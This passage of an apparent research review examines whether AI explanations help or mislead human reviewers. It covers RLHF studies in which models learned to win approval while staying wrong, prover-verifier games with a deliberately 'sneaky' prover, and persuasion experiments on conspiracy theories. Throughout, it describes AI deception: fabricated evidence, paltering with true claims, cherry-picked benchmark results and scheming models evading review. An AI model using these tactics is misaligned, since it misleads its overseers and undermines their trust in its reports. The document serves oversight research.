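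People then judged answers the models had given before and after training, without knowing which were which. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes per question and could look at the story. The stories averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), more than most people can read in that time. Ten engineering and computer science students had ten minutes per program and could write and run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts.

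| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval | Wrong verdicts, before and after | False acceptance rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story questions, verdicts on similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Story questions, Chatbot Arena | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The models' answers were hardly more correct after training. In the first row, the readers ended up doing worse than chance. Wen and colleagues counted false acceptances only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the increase can't come from the trained model failing on different questions. The judges also seem to have tried just as hard. The readers used their full three minutes in both cases, and the students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs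 (558 seconds, compared with 540).

Training removed the signs of error that judges had looked for but left many of the errors in place. Before training, the model might begin by defending one answer and end by defending the other, or invent evidence that had nothing to do with the question. After training, it still invented evidence, but the evidence was more convincing and the model defended the same answer throughout. Its programs were more tangled, so the students relied more on their own tests, which the programs tended to pass. One program passed all four of a student's tests but only 26.8% of the official ones.

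### A reward model that never saw the story

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argued in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026) that faults in the experiment may have caused much of this result. They had planned to build on the work and first reran its code for the story questions. The trained models each gave one letter, either A or B, in about 98% of their answers.

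Chandna and colleagues traced this to missing text. During training, the code cut each story to fewer than 500 tokens before the model saw it. They used GPT-4o to check whether the shortened story still contained enough information to settle the question, and for 86% to 88% of questions it did not. The reward model saw none of the story, only the question, the two possible answers and the argument it was scoring. In most cases, then, the model couldn't find the right answer and the reward model couldn't have recognised it, so the model could raise its score only by sounding better.

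They then gave both models the whole story, which required a newer model that could handle longer texts. They also had it write out its reasoning before answering. Its accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during approval training. In the original experiment, accuracy had gone from about 52% to about 50%.

Chandna and colleagues also ran a version that kept the newer model and the other changes but removed the story. Accuracy stayed close to guessing, but unlike in the original experiment, it did not fall as the reward rose. The missing story therefore cannot be the whole explanation, and Chandna and colleagues go too far when they attribute the original pattern entirely to it, though their comparison does show that the pattern is fragile.

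The original researchers replied that they had withheld the story from the reward model on purpose. They argued that real raters don't have time to check long documents, that training software commonly shortens texts, and that many companies lack the computing power to avoid this. They still describe the misleading behaviour as unintended, though they accept that people can disagree about where to draw the line. Chandna and colleagues point out that the 2024 paper mentions neither choice. They note that judges in the earlier studies it followed had help that this reward model lacked, such as a tool that checked whether quotations were genuine.

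The reply has some force for alignment proposals, since raters on a hard-to-supervise task may also lack the facts needed to answer the question. But the model in this experiment lacked those facts too, so the 2024 result is evidence about an AI that can win approval only by sounding right. It is weaker evidence about an AI that could also win approval by giving correct answers.

In their re-examination, Chandna and colleagues repeated none of the human trials, and they reran only the story questions with the Chatbot Arena reward model. For the programs, they found that the code had cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited answers to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense programs, but they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect on that task.

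Higher accuracy also doesn't mean a lower false acceptance rate. A model with 72% accuracy is still wrong 28% of the time, and nobody asked people to judge those wrong answers. Suppose they were as convincing as the wrong answers in the second row of the table. Out of 100 answers, people would have accepted about 24 wrong ones before training (47% of 51) and about 20 after it (70% of 28). They would accept slightly fewer wrong answers in total, but would be much less likely to catch any particular one.

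Chandna and colleagues agree that training on human feedback can reward models for misleading people. They say the problem is clear in theory and that it has occurred in products trained on users' reactions. But they doubt that the 2024 experiment shows how strong the effect is when a developer pays raters and gives them what they need.

### Rewarding only correct answers

If raters are the problem, a developer could instead reward answers that match an answer key. Wen and colleagues tried this as a comparison and had people judge the answers to 160 of the questions. Correctness rose, and the false acceptance rate rose much less than under approval training.

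The effect on people's judgement differed between the tasks. On the story questions, the reward had depended only on the chosen answer, so training did not encourage the model to argue well. Its arguments became unconvincing, and judges often chose "not sure". On the programs, judges became more confident and their confidence matched their accuracy better, possibly because the tests mark the program itself.

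Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) found a more extreme version of the first result in an OpenAI study, *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*. They rewarded a model from the GPT-4 family only for correct final answers to grade-school maths problems. The model became very accurate, but its solutions grew longer as it began to solve each problem in several ways. Late in training the solutions were largely unintelligible, although the answers were still right.

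People had 45 seconds to decide whether each solution was correct. They had judged the model's solutions reliably before this training, but afterwards they were slower and less accurate. The decline was greatest on problems that the model could not reliably solve, where readers most need to notice mistakes. Rewarding only correctness doesn't train a model to persuade people, but it doesn't train the model to be clear either.

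### Rewarding answers that a weaker model can check

Kirchner and colleagues then tried to reward clarity directly, with a method based on the prover-verifier game that Anil and colleagues had proposed in 2021. One model, the prover, writes a solution to a problem. A much smaller model, the verifier, reads the solution and scores how likely it is to be correct. The verifier takes the place of a person who is less capable than the AI. Ideally the pair would have two properties:

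- Completeness: the prover solves every problem correctly, and the verifier accepts every one of those solutions.
- Soundness: no prover of the same kind can get the verifier to accept an incorrect solution, even if it is trying to.

Let v(x, z) be the verifier's score for solution z to problem x, from 0 (certainly wrong) to 1 (certainly right). Completeness requires that the helpful prover's solution is always correct and always scores 1. Soundness requires a score of 0 for every incorrect solution that any prover of the same kind could write. For a review team, completeness would mean accepting every good proposal, and soundness would mean a false acceptance rate of zero.

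Kirchner and colleagues proved that, under idealised assumptions, the game has a stable outcome exactly when both properties hold. The proof assumes the prover can produce any solution, and training real models is not guaranteed to reach that outcome. In practice they looked for an approximation, in which the verifier accepts most of the helpful prover's correct solutions and is hard to fool with limited effort.

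Each round of training starts with the verifier. It learns from pairs of solutions to the same problem, one correct and one incorrect, to score the correct one higher. If the correct solution scores V₁ and the incorrect one V₂, the verifier's loss (the number that training tries to reduce) is −log σ(V₁ − V₂), where σ(d) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵈ) turns the difference into a probability. The loss is about 0.13 if the correct solution scores 2 points higher and about 2.13 if it scores 2 points lower. A small extra penalty keeps the scores near zero, but unlike v, they are not limited to the range from 0 to 1.

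The prover learns next, by trial and error. Its instructions tell it to be helpful half the time and sneaky the other half, which means writing an incorrect solution that looks correct. In either role, it writes a batch of solutions to a problem, and the verifier scores each one. Any solution that scores at or below the batch average earns −1. A solution that scores above the average earns the difference if it suits the role (correct for helpful, incorrect for sneaky) and loses the difference if it doesn't.

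In this example with invented scores, the model has written the same four solutions in each role, and the average score is 1.5. The last column shows what the reward would be if only the verifier's approval counted.

| Solution | Verifier's score | Score minus average | Reward if helpful | Reward if sneaky | Reward for convincingness alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: correct, easy to follow | 4 | 2.5 | 2.5 | −2.5 | 4 |
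| B: correct, hard to follow | 0 | −1.5 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| C: incorrect, convincing | 3 | 1.5 | −1.5 | 1.5 | 3 |
| D: incorrect, unconvincing | −1 | −2.5 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

In the helpful role, the model earns nothing for being right unless the verifier can tell that it is right, so it has a reason to write A instead of B. It does worst by writing C, which would have earned almost as much as A if only convincingness counted.

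The rule is less strict about mistakes that are only slightly convincing. If C had scored half a point above the average, the helpful role would have lost 0.5 points for it, less than the 1 point it loses for D. Kirchner and colleagues chose the flat penalty to put convincingness ahead of correctness, because a stricter rule, which gave the same low reward to every solution that didn't suit the role, had worked worse. They suspect that under the stricter rule the helpful and sneaky solutions quickly took on different styles, so the verifier could score them well by recognising the style without checking the maths.

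With the rule they kept, a very small model could almost always tell the two roles apart by the end of the first round, but by the last round it could do little better than guess. Similarly, a human reviewer who has learned what an honest author's work looks like may seem to be a good judge of correctness until a dishonest author copies the style.

Both models return to their original state at the start of each round. Only the verifier's examples change, growing to include solutions that fooled verifiers in earlier rounds. To test the verifiers, Kirchner and colleagues trained separate provers to attack them. The attacks needed more training to succeed in later rounds. The most robust verifiers had about a hundredth of the prover's computing power, and after the first round no attack beat them within the time allowed.

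### One model in both roles

The helpful prover and the sneaky prover are the same model with different instructions. The sneaky prover is told to add a subtle flaw that changes the answer, keep the explanation detailed and coherent, and not point out the flaw. The same training rounds taught the model both to be clear in the helpful role and to mislead in the sneaky one.

Its early sneaky solutions contained several obvious mistakes or went off topic. Later ones were mostly sound. In one, two flatmates need to paint 1,150 square feet, and a gallon of paint covers 400. The solution divides 1,150 by 400, gets 3.25 instead of 2.875, and rounds up to four gallons instead of three. The later steps follow correctly from that error, so each flatmate pays $100 instead of $75. When GPT-4 graded small portions of the sneaky solutions, the average grade rose over the rounds, but the worst portion of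 each solution still got a very low grade.

Kirchner and colleagues suggest that the sneaky prover's solutions could help train AI critics to find subtle errors. But a developer who trained a research assistant this way would also have trained an AI that can write flawed work on request. The experiment doesn't show whether the helpful training alone would have improved this ability, because the model always learned both roles together.

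A developer could train the helpful and sneaky models separately and delete the sneaky one afterwards. This is technically possible, since the provers that attacked the verifiers were separate models. It might also improve the helpful model's accuracy, which dropped at the end of each round, possibly because the model shared its weights with the sneaky one. But separate models might drift into different styles more easily, and the verifier would then learn less about correctness.

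### What people could check in 45 seconds

The verifier is only a substitute for people, so Kirchner and colleagues also tested whether people found the solutions easier to check. In the main test, 75 people made 15,983 judgements on a balanced mix of correct and incorrect solutions, with the same 45-second limit. They could not use a calculator or scratch paper, and nobody told them whether they were right.

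People judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately and more quickly as the rounds went on. By the end, they did about as well as they had with the model's solutions before this training, when it had learned mainly from maths written by people. The method made the model considerably more accurate while keeping its solutions about as clear.

Kirchner and colleagues were surprised that training the prover to write for a small model made its solutions clearer to people, because nobody had trained it for that. The effect depended on the verifier's size. Verifiers with about a thousandth to a sixtieth of the prover's computing power worked similarly. With a verifier a tenth the size of the smallest of these, training became unstable and the solutions filled up with repetitive phrases. A verifier as large as the prover didn't get harder to fool, and the solutions became hard to read. The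 researchers suspect that a very weak verifier can't check the work at all, and that a prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier like itself, but they could not rule out poor training settings as the cause.

The incorrect solutions in this test were mistakes that the model made while trying to be helpful. To test whether people could catch deliberate flaws, Kirchner and colleagues relied on an earlier pilot in which ten people had one minute per solution. They caught fewer of these flaws in later rounds, though their accuracy remained comparatively high. The researchers call the pilot potentially flawed because everyone saw the rounds in order over about a month, so practice could have hidden part of the decline or fatigue could have caused part of it.

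There is decent evidence that this training makes honest work easier to judge, at least for short maths problems. The evidence about how often people accept deliberately flawed work is much weaker, though a developer would want it most before trusting an AI that might be scheming.

### The legibility tax

Kirchner and colleagues trained one model to be checkable and another only to be correct, and the checkable model was less accurate. They call this loss a legibility tax, a term they take from Leike. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put the checkable model's accuracy at about 60% and the other's at about 80%.

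Whether clarity is worth the lost accuracy depends on how people use the answers. If people use them without checking, the more accurate model is better. Suppose instead that people review 100 answers from each model and reject the ones they think are wrong. They accept 70% of the correct answers and 40% of the wrong ones from the hard-to-read model, compared with 90% and 10% from the clear model. These acceptance rates are invented.

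| Model | Correct answers | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct share of those accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded for correctness only | 80 | 56 | 8 | 88% |
| Rewarded for checkable answers | 60 | 54 | 4 | 93% |

The team gets nearly as many correct answers from the less accurate model and half as many mistakes. That could be a good trade in alignment research. If the acceptance rates differed less, the loss of accuracy could easily outweigh the benefit.

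Kirchner and colleagues suspected that their method made the tax look larger than it needs to be, because they had trained the model's working, the text it writes while solving a problem, to be readable. A model may solve problems better if nobody restricts its working, and a second model could then turn the result into an explanation for readers. They also worried that training the working directly might teach a model to hide what it is trying to do.

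Kim and Lee tried this split. They trained one model, the solver, only to get maths problems right. A second model, the translator, rewrote each solution in a form that a small verifier could check, and it had to keep the solver's answer. The translator also had a sneaky role, in which it learned to write convincing arguments for wrong answers. In that role, they gave it the correct answer so that it could avoid that answer.

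| Model | Accuracy on 1,024 test problems |
|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6% |
| Solver | 57.0% |
| Solver and translator | 56.9% |
| One model trained in an ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3% |

The translator gave the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so the tax almost disappeared. But the ordinary game did much worse here than at OpenAI, where the gap was smaller and the models stronger. Kim and Lee acknowledge that their ordinary prover may have done badly partly because it couldn't reason before writing its solution. If so, some of the improvement came from letting a model think first rather than from splitting the task.

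They also did not run a test with people. They observed that the translator's solutions generally became shorter and more structured, but such solutions can be harder to reject when they are wrong. To judge whether to trust the answer, a reader needs the translation of a wrong solution to look wrong.

The translator must keep the solver's answer even when it is wrong, as it was in 43% of the test problems. Kim and Lee's reward turns negative when the translator makes a wrong answer convincing, but the values they used weaken this penalty. The translator wrote four versions of each solution, and the researchers measured each version's score in standard deviations from the average of the four. No version in a group of four can be more than about 1.7 above the average, so a convincing version of a wrong answer lost at most about 1.7 points, while an unconvincing one lost a flat 2. The translator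 therefore earned a higher reward on the solver's mistakes by being convincing. The verifier also learned from these versions and may have come to reject them, but nobody has measured how often a person would reject them.

Splitting the two jobs also means the explanation doesn't show how the AI reached its answer, which was Wentworth's worry. This does little harm in maths. But an alignment proposal may depend on judgements that no reader can check step by step, such as which experiments the AI considered relevant, and a translator could leave out the reasons that mattered.

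### Without an answer key

The methods that worked best in these studies all relied on known answers. In the prover-verifier game, researchers need them to teach the verifier which solutions are right and to reward both the helpful and sneaky roles. Kirchner and colleagues expect their method to be less useful where nobody can collect such answers, and alignment proposals on hard-to-supervise questions are one such case.

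In one experiment, they gave the prover no roles and rewarded it only with the verifier's score, whether or not its answer was correct, as in the last column of the table of four solutions. This is close to ordinary approval training. In each round, they continued training until fewer than 20% of the prover's answers were correct. With most sizes of verifier, this collapse generally took longer in later rounds, because the verifier had learned from earlier failures. But it could learn from them only because the researchers had an answer key to mark them with. In the same flawed pilot, people judged the solutions no more accurately as the rounds went on.

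Using human reviewers' verdicts as the key would not solve the problem. If reviewers mistakenly marked solution C, the convincing wrong one, as correct, its reward in the helpful role would change from −1.5 to 1.5, and the verifier would learn to score similar solutions higher. Random mistakes would mostly average out over thousands of examples, but mistakes caused by a flaw that reviewers always missed would not.

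Kirchner and colleagues suggest other signals for problems without an answer key. One is consistency, or whether a model reaches the same answer when it tries a problem several times. This catches careless slips, but a model that makes the same mistake every time would pass. They also suggest rewarding models for convincing a judge in a debate, where an opponent can point out mistakes.

A developer could also train a model to be clear on problems with known answers and hope that it stays clear on others. Kirchner and colleagues think this might work if the training covers many different subjects, but they used a single set of maths problems and did not test the idea. Developers could start testing it now by training a model on maths and programming, having it explain alignment proposals in which experts have planted flaws, and measuring how many of the flawed proposals reviewers accept.

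The worst outcome would be a model that carries over only the style of its maths explanations to other subjects. In the maths problems, a numbered list of short steps is useful because readers can check each step. In an alignment proposal, the same list could make each step look checkable when the decisive one is a guess about how a stronger AI will behave. Reviewers who had learned from the maths problems to trust that format would probably be easier to mislead than reviewers who had never seen it.

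## Restricting an AI to honest explanation

When nobody has an answer key, a developer may still be able to stop an AI from misleading people, even if it can't train the AI to be clear. It could warn readers to be careful, or cap the length and speed of the AI's messages. Such caps removed the AI's lead over expert debaters. Neither measure separates sound arguments from flawed ones. Requiring the AI to make only accurate claims might, if arguments for false conclusions need false claims more than arguments for true conclusions do.

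Costello and colleagues tested such a rule in the third of four experiments, which involved 3,996 US adults in total.

### Arguing for and against a conspiracy theory

Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their confidence that it was true from 0 to 100. Only those who gave a rating between 25 and 75 then talked with an AI, which was randomly assigned to argue for or against the theory. They typically sent it four or five messages, and in the first three studies the median conversation lasted under six minutes. Then they rated the theory again. An AI fact-checker with web search classed 91% of the theories as false and 2% as true, so an AI that argued for a theory was nearly always arguing for a falsehood.

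In the first two studies, the researchers told the AI to make the most compelling case it could and allowed it to invent evidence. Study 1 used a version of GPT-4o that the AI safety organisation FAR.AI had retrained to remove almost all its safeguards. Studies 2 and 3 used the standard version, but in Study 3 the researchers told it to use only accurate claims.

| Study and model | Participants | Rise in belief when the AI argued for the theory | Fall in belief when it argued against | False claims when arguing for | False claims when arguing against |
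|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: GPT-4o without safeguards | 1,092 | 13.6 points | 12.1 points | 26.5% | 11.8% |
| 2: standard GPT-4o | 814 | 11.9 points | 12.9 points | 22.8% | 4.5% |
| 3: standard GPT-4o, accurate claims only | 818 | 4.6 points | 11.0 points | 5.9% | 4.0% |

In Studies 1 and 2, the AI misled people about as well as it corrected them, and the small differences could be due to chance. The standard model's safeguards made little difference, since the model argued for the theory in 97% of the conversations in which the researchers told it to.

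Arguing for the truth produced more large changes in belief, a difference the averages don't show. In Study 1, 16% of the people who heard the case against their theory changed their confidence by at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. Someone whose confidence moves from 55 to 65 may not act any differently, but someone who moves from 55 to 15 probably will.

Participants in these two studies also rated the misleading AI's arguments as better. In Study 1, its arguments scored 4.11 out of 5 for strength, compared with 3.84 for the arguments against the theory. Participants rated the two AIs as about equally unbiased. Costello and colleagues suggest that the misleading AI seemed less adversarial because people had picked theories they half believed, so only the other AI had to challenge them. The preference may not be general, since ratings were slightly higher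 for the AI that argued against the theory when the researchers pooled all four studies and counted only conversations in which the AI argued as instructed.

The researchers then told the misled participants that the AI had probably given them false information, and had a fresh copy of GPT-4o rebut each false claim. In Study 1 this lowered belief by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. The correction was possible because the facts were already known, but a team misled by an alignment proposal would first have to discover that something was wrong with it.

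### The instruction to be accurate

In Study 3, the researchers stopped allowing the AI to invent evidence and told it to "always use accurate and truthful arguments" while still trying to persuade. The misleading effect fell from 11.9 points to 4.6. The corrective effect fell from 12.9 to 11.0, a change that could easily be due to chance. This is the best evidence so far that a developer can make an AI much less able to mislead people while keeping most of its ability to inform them.

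The comparison between Studies 2 and 3 has some weaknesses. The researchers recruited the two groups separately, and the people in Study 3 were about eleven years younger on average. The researchers didn't preregister Study 3, though they repeated the design and main analysis of Study 2. They removed the AI's permission to lie and also told it to be truthful, so the comparison doesn't show how well the AI would mislead people without either the permission or the instruction, which is the usual situation of a research assistant. The gap between 4.6 and 11.0 is more reliable because the researchers randomly assigned people to the two sides within Study 3.

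Much of that gap arose because the AI made no real attempt to argue for the theory in 14.8% of the conversations in which it was supposed to. The researchers read 60 of these and found that the model had often begun by presenting accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory. Across the full 14.8%, belief fell by 14.4 points on average. Since the overall average was a rise of 4.6 points, belief in the remaining conversations must have risen by nearly 8 points, about two-thirds of the effect in Study 2.

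When Costello and colleagues compared only conversations in which the AI followed its instructions, or would have, the misleading effect was about 3 points smaller than the corrective one, a difference barely distinguishable from chance. This smaller gap is probably the better guide for research, because an AI that hasn't detected a flaw in its proposal has no reason to start arguing against it halfway through the explanation.

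### Misleading with true claims

Under the instruction, the fact-checker rated only 5.9% of the misleading AI's claims as false, less than one per conversation. This standard was lenient, since a claim counted as false only if it scored below 40 out of 100 for accuracy, but the average score was 85.6. People still came to believe the theories more, even in the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, where belief rose by 5.1 points in Study 3 and by more than 10 in the earlier studies.

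Costello and colleagues call this paltering, or using true statements to create a false impression. An AI can pick out suggestive facts, leave out their context, or place two true claims side by side so that the reader infers a connection. The reader then reaches a wrong conclusion even though each claim passes a fact-check. Some of the rise in belief may have been reasonable, since a person had just learned a true fact that supported the theory. But a reader who doesn't know what the AI left out can't tell how much weight that fact deserves.

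The same thing can happen in research even when the AI invents no results. Suppose that 20 of an AI's 100 training methods work, and that the AI tries each method on 20 independent benchmarks. A method that works shows a clear improvement on any one benchmark 80% of the time, and a useless one does so 5% of the time, by luck. The AI's write-up of a method describes one benchmark on which the method succeeded.

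An AI can mislead a reviewer with a write-up in which every sentence is true. Suppose it tests a method 20 times and reports only the best result, which is a success. A reviewer who thinks this was the only test will take the success as strong evidence, because it is 16 times as likely for a method that works as for a useless one. That raises the chance that the method works from 20% to 80%. But a useless method has a 64% chance of at least one success in 20 tests, and a method that works is almost certain to have one, so the chance that the method works is actually about 28%.

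A complete log of the AI's runs would help this reviewer, but checking the sentences more carefully would not. The automated researchers described by Chen and colleagues could not select results in this way, because they had to write each mini-paper before seeing any results. This safeguard doesn't stop an AI from citing only the earlier work that favours its method, or from leaving out an objection it can't answer well. A reviewer needs to know the subject well to notice these omissions.

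### Models that refuse to mislead

Study 4 examined whether newer models hold back without an instruction to be accurate. The 1,272 participants each talked with one of four leading models, all with their developers' usual safeguards. The researchers again gave the models permission to invent evidence. The table shows the results when they told each model to argue for the theory.

| Model | Conversations in which it argued for the theory | Its claims rated false | Change in belief |
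|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 40.7% | +23.2 points |
| Grok 4 | 94% | 82.1% | +20.9 points |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | 88.6% | +16.1 points |
| GPT-5.2 | 21% | 3.6% | −14.0 points |

The researchers had told GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, to strengthen people's belief in their theory, but it argued against the theory in 62.5% of these conversations and openly refused in another 15.6%. People who talked with it believed their theory less afterward. The other three models misled people at least as effectively as GPT-4o had. When told to argue against the theories, they lowered belief by 17 to 25 points.

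Claude Opus 4.6 made false claims at about half the rate of Gemini and Grok, and it raised belief the most. With four models, that could be a coincidence, but it fits the evidence from Study 3 that persuasion does not depend much on false claims.

Participants in Study 4 also wrote a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and said how likely they would be to publish it. After the AI argued against the theory, the share who would publish a post supporting it fell by 24 percentage points. After Claude or Grok argued for the theory, the share rose by only about 9 points, which could be chance. People may be more careful about claims they put their names to, which would be encouraging for review teams that sign off on proposals. But the posts were hypothetical, and participants may have held back out of embarrassment. Publicly supporting a conspiracy theory can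 damage a person's reputation in a way that accepting a well-written research proposal usually doesn't.

It is easier to test how readily a model agrees to mislead than how well it misleads, because the first test needs no human participants. *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025) describes such a test from FAR.AI, the Attempt to Persuade Eval. One model tries to persuade a simulated user, and another judges whether each message is an attempt at persuasion. The 600 topics range from harmless facts and opinions, such as that cake is better than pie, to conspiracy theories and serious crimes. Another category covers attempts to undermine human control, such as convincing a user to give an AI full access to a computer system.

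Every model agreed to persuade on harmless topics, and many agreed on the harmful ones. GPT-4o refused on only 10% to 40% of the plainly harmful topics, depending on the kind of harm, and almost never refused after the researchers retrained it to remove its safeguards. Claude 4 Opus, one of the more cautious models, still tried to persuade in about 30% of cases on the most ethically fraught topics. After the researchers reported their findings to Google, a later version of Gemini 2.5 was more than 50 percentage points less willing to persuade on extreme topics.

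Developers can make models less willing to mislead, but improvement on one kind of topic may not carry over to others. Gemini 3 Pro, a later model, still argued for conspiracy theories in 88% of conversations. Refusals also depend on the model recognising the request as harmful. A request to explain a training method looks harmless whether or not the method works, because the team isn't asking to be persuaded of anything false.

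### Knowing what is true in new research

The instruction to be accurate worked in Study 3 because GPT-4o could usually tell which claims were accurate. Costello and colleagues were partly testing this ability, and the rise in accuracy shows that it was good enough for the model to follow the instruction. But people have written a great deal about the moon landing and the Kennedy assassination, much of it to rebut conspiracy theories, and GPT-4o's training data probably included those rebuttals.

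New research has no established literature to check an explanation against. When an AI explains its own experiments, it can accurately report what it ran and what the results were, and a team can compare this with the logs. But if the AI claims that those results show a stronger model would behave well, neither it nor the reviewers may have anything to compare the claim with. An instruction to be accurate can stop an AI from stating what it believes to be false, but not from stating a mistake that it believes. If earlier training on human approval has left the AI with errors that reviewers tend to miss, it may honestly repeat them.

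The model may also overreach if it runs out of facts, as GPT-4o apparently did in the political experiments when researchers told it to present a lot of evidence. A research assistant could do the same when asked for a thorough defence of its proposal.

The AI must also be willing to follow the instruction. A scheming AI would follow it where people could check, and would break it or mislead people with true statements where they couldn't. Study 3 doesn't test this case, since GPT-4o had no known reason to want people to believe the conspiracy theories. GPT-5.2's refusals show that a developer can produce a model that resists an instruction to deceive, which is useful against a malicious user, but they don't show what a model would do if it wanted to deceive people itself.

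A developer could test the first of these problems by asking a model to explain findings published after its training data ends, with and without the instruction to be accurate, and counting the false claims. If the instruction helped much less than it did with conspiracy theories, the developer would know that its effect depends on what the model has already read.

### How developers' safety frameworks treat persuasion

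AI developers publish frameworks that list the dangerous abilities they test for and the safeguards they apply to models that have them. In the first version of its Preparedness Framework (December 2023), OpenAI tracked persuasion as one of four risk categories and graded models from low to critical on each. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), OpenAI announced that it would handle persuasion outside the framework, which now tracks biological and chemical, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement capabilities. A model that reaches the "High" level in any of these needs adequate safeguards before release, but no level of persuasiveness triggers this requirement.

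OpenAI tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. Its announcement didn't specify which of these conditions persuasion fails. It may well fail the last, because political persuasion usually works slowly and people can counter it, as the corrections did in the conspiracy experiments. Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a wider matter for society and regulators. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objected strongly to the removal of persuasion and pointed out that it was no longer even among the categories OpenAI was researching.

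The condition about remedy fits alignment proposals badly, because a team that deploys a powerful model on the basis of a flawed safety argument may be unable to correct the mistake.

OpenAI now relies partly on its Model Spec, a public description of how it wants its models to behave, along with investigations of misuse and limits on political campaigning. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that the Spec's five core values, after an October 2026 update, include honesty and human agency. Models should be open about what they know and don't know, and help users make their own decisions. These are good rules for a research assistant, and on new questions an instruction to be open about uncertainty is more useful than an instruction to be accurate. But OpenAI acknowledges that its current models don't yet fully reflect the updated Spec, and a team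 can't learn from a rule about behaviour how often its reviewers accept flawed work.

The Preparedness Framework may soon change again. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI said in August 2026 it was rewriting the framework. The reasons, a model's cyberattack during testing and another model's cyber abilities, were unrelated to persuasion.

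Google, by contrast, introduced a threshold for harmful manipulation in September 2025 (Google DeepMind, 2025). The threshold remains in the April 2026 version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which was still the newest in late September, according to *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* (Rijo, 2026). A model reaches the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts", to a degree that could reasonably be expected to add severe harm compared with a world without generative AI. Google calls the threshold exploratory and expects that it may change substantially.

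Google DeepMind (2026) measures both how effective a model's manipulation is and how often the model attempts it. Researchers record participants' attitudes, randomly assign the participants to a condition with or without AI, and then measure their attitudes again, along with their behaviour. Counting attempts helps distinguish manipulation from honest explanation, which measuring belief change alone can't do. In Study 1 by Costello and colleagues, for example, the AI that informed people would have looked almost as dangerous as the one that misled them if judged only by belief change.

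Google's threshold does not cover an AI that explains research to the company's own staff. Google classes harmful manipulation as misuse, meaning somebody uses the model to harm others, and requires safeguards against it only when releasing a model outside the company. It recommends moderate security for models that reach the threshold, partly because the harm would develop slowly and society could defend itself. A few reviewers with a week to read a proposal have much less time and help than society would.

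Google has separate thresholds for AI research and misalignment, which do apply to high-risk uses inside the company. Two of them concern how much a model speeds up or automates AI development. A lower one, for "stealth and situational awareness", is for models that understand their situation and can evade basic oversight well enough that Google can't rule out that they will significantly undermine human control. A model that deliberately slipped flawed research past reviewers might reach this lower threshold. Google would then assess the risk periodically and could add monitoring.

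A model that had only learned to write what reviewers approve of might not reach this threshold, because it would not be evading anyone. It could also speed up research enough to reach the other thresholds without anyone measuring whether its explanations helped or misled reviewers. Google could measure this by adapting the human experiments it already runs to use research proposals with known flaws.

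## Helping readers judge: feedback, warnings and opposing AIs

Restricting an AI does not make its readers better at judging what it tells them, so a developer could also give them feedback on the AI's earlier answers, warn them about its aims, or have a second AI argue against it.

Feedback made people trust an unreliable adviser less in experiments by Jones and colleagues. But it depends on someone knowing the right answers, and a team reading a new alignment proposal would often get it too late. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* suggests that people who let an AI correct their false beliefs get no better at spotting false claims on their own.

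### Warning people about persuasion

*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) compared two kinds of notice. In July 2026, 1,500 UK adults each rated one of 60 policies, talked with a chatbot that argued for it, and rated it again. The chatbot ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra. Its instructions, which had worked best in the 2025 political experiments, were to use facts and evidence and to hide its aim. The researchers chose policies on which people had been fairly easy to persuade in those experiments.

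One group saw no notice. For at least ten seconds, a second group saw a card saying that their conversation partner was an AI. The third group's card added the position the chatbot would argue for, its actual instructions, and the fact that it had been told to conceal its goal. A banner repeated the main point during the conversation.

Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points out of 100 without a notice and by 13.1 points with the AI label, but by only 6.3 points among people who had read the chatbot's instructions. The label probably made little difference because at least 98% of every group knew that they had talked with an AI. People who knew the chatbot's aim said they had argued against the chatbot more in their heads, and they rated it as more manipulative.

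A notice like this works only if someone knows the AI's aim and reports it truthfully. Training on human approval may teach a research assistant to win agreement even if its instructions tell it only to explain. A notice that quoted those instructions would then wrongly reassure the reader.

A general warning avoids this problem. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports two experiments with 3,208 Americans. Some first read a few sentences saying that AI models can sound confident and still be wrong, can be prompted to persuade, and may present only one side. In the first experiment, participants then discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1, which used either facts or emotional appeals. In the second, participants discussed one of 15 political questions with Grok 4.5, and a third group also learned which side the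 model would take.

Across both experiments, the warnings reduced opinion change by 48%, with a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. In the second experiment, the warning that named the AI's side did not clearly improve on the general one (it reduced opinion change by 3.5 points, compared with 3.2). The warnings seem to help because they tell readers that the AI may have a motive, which the UK label left out. The paper has not yet been peer reviewed, and the effect of the general warning in the second experiment was just short of statistical significance.

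### What a warning does to true claims

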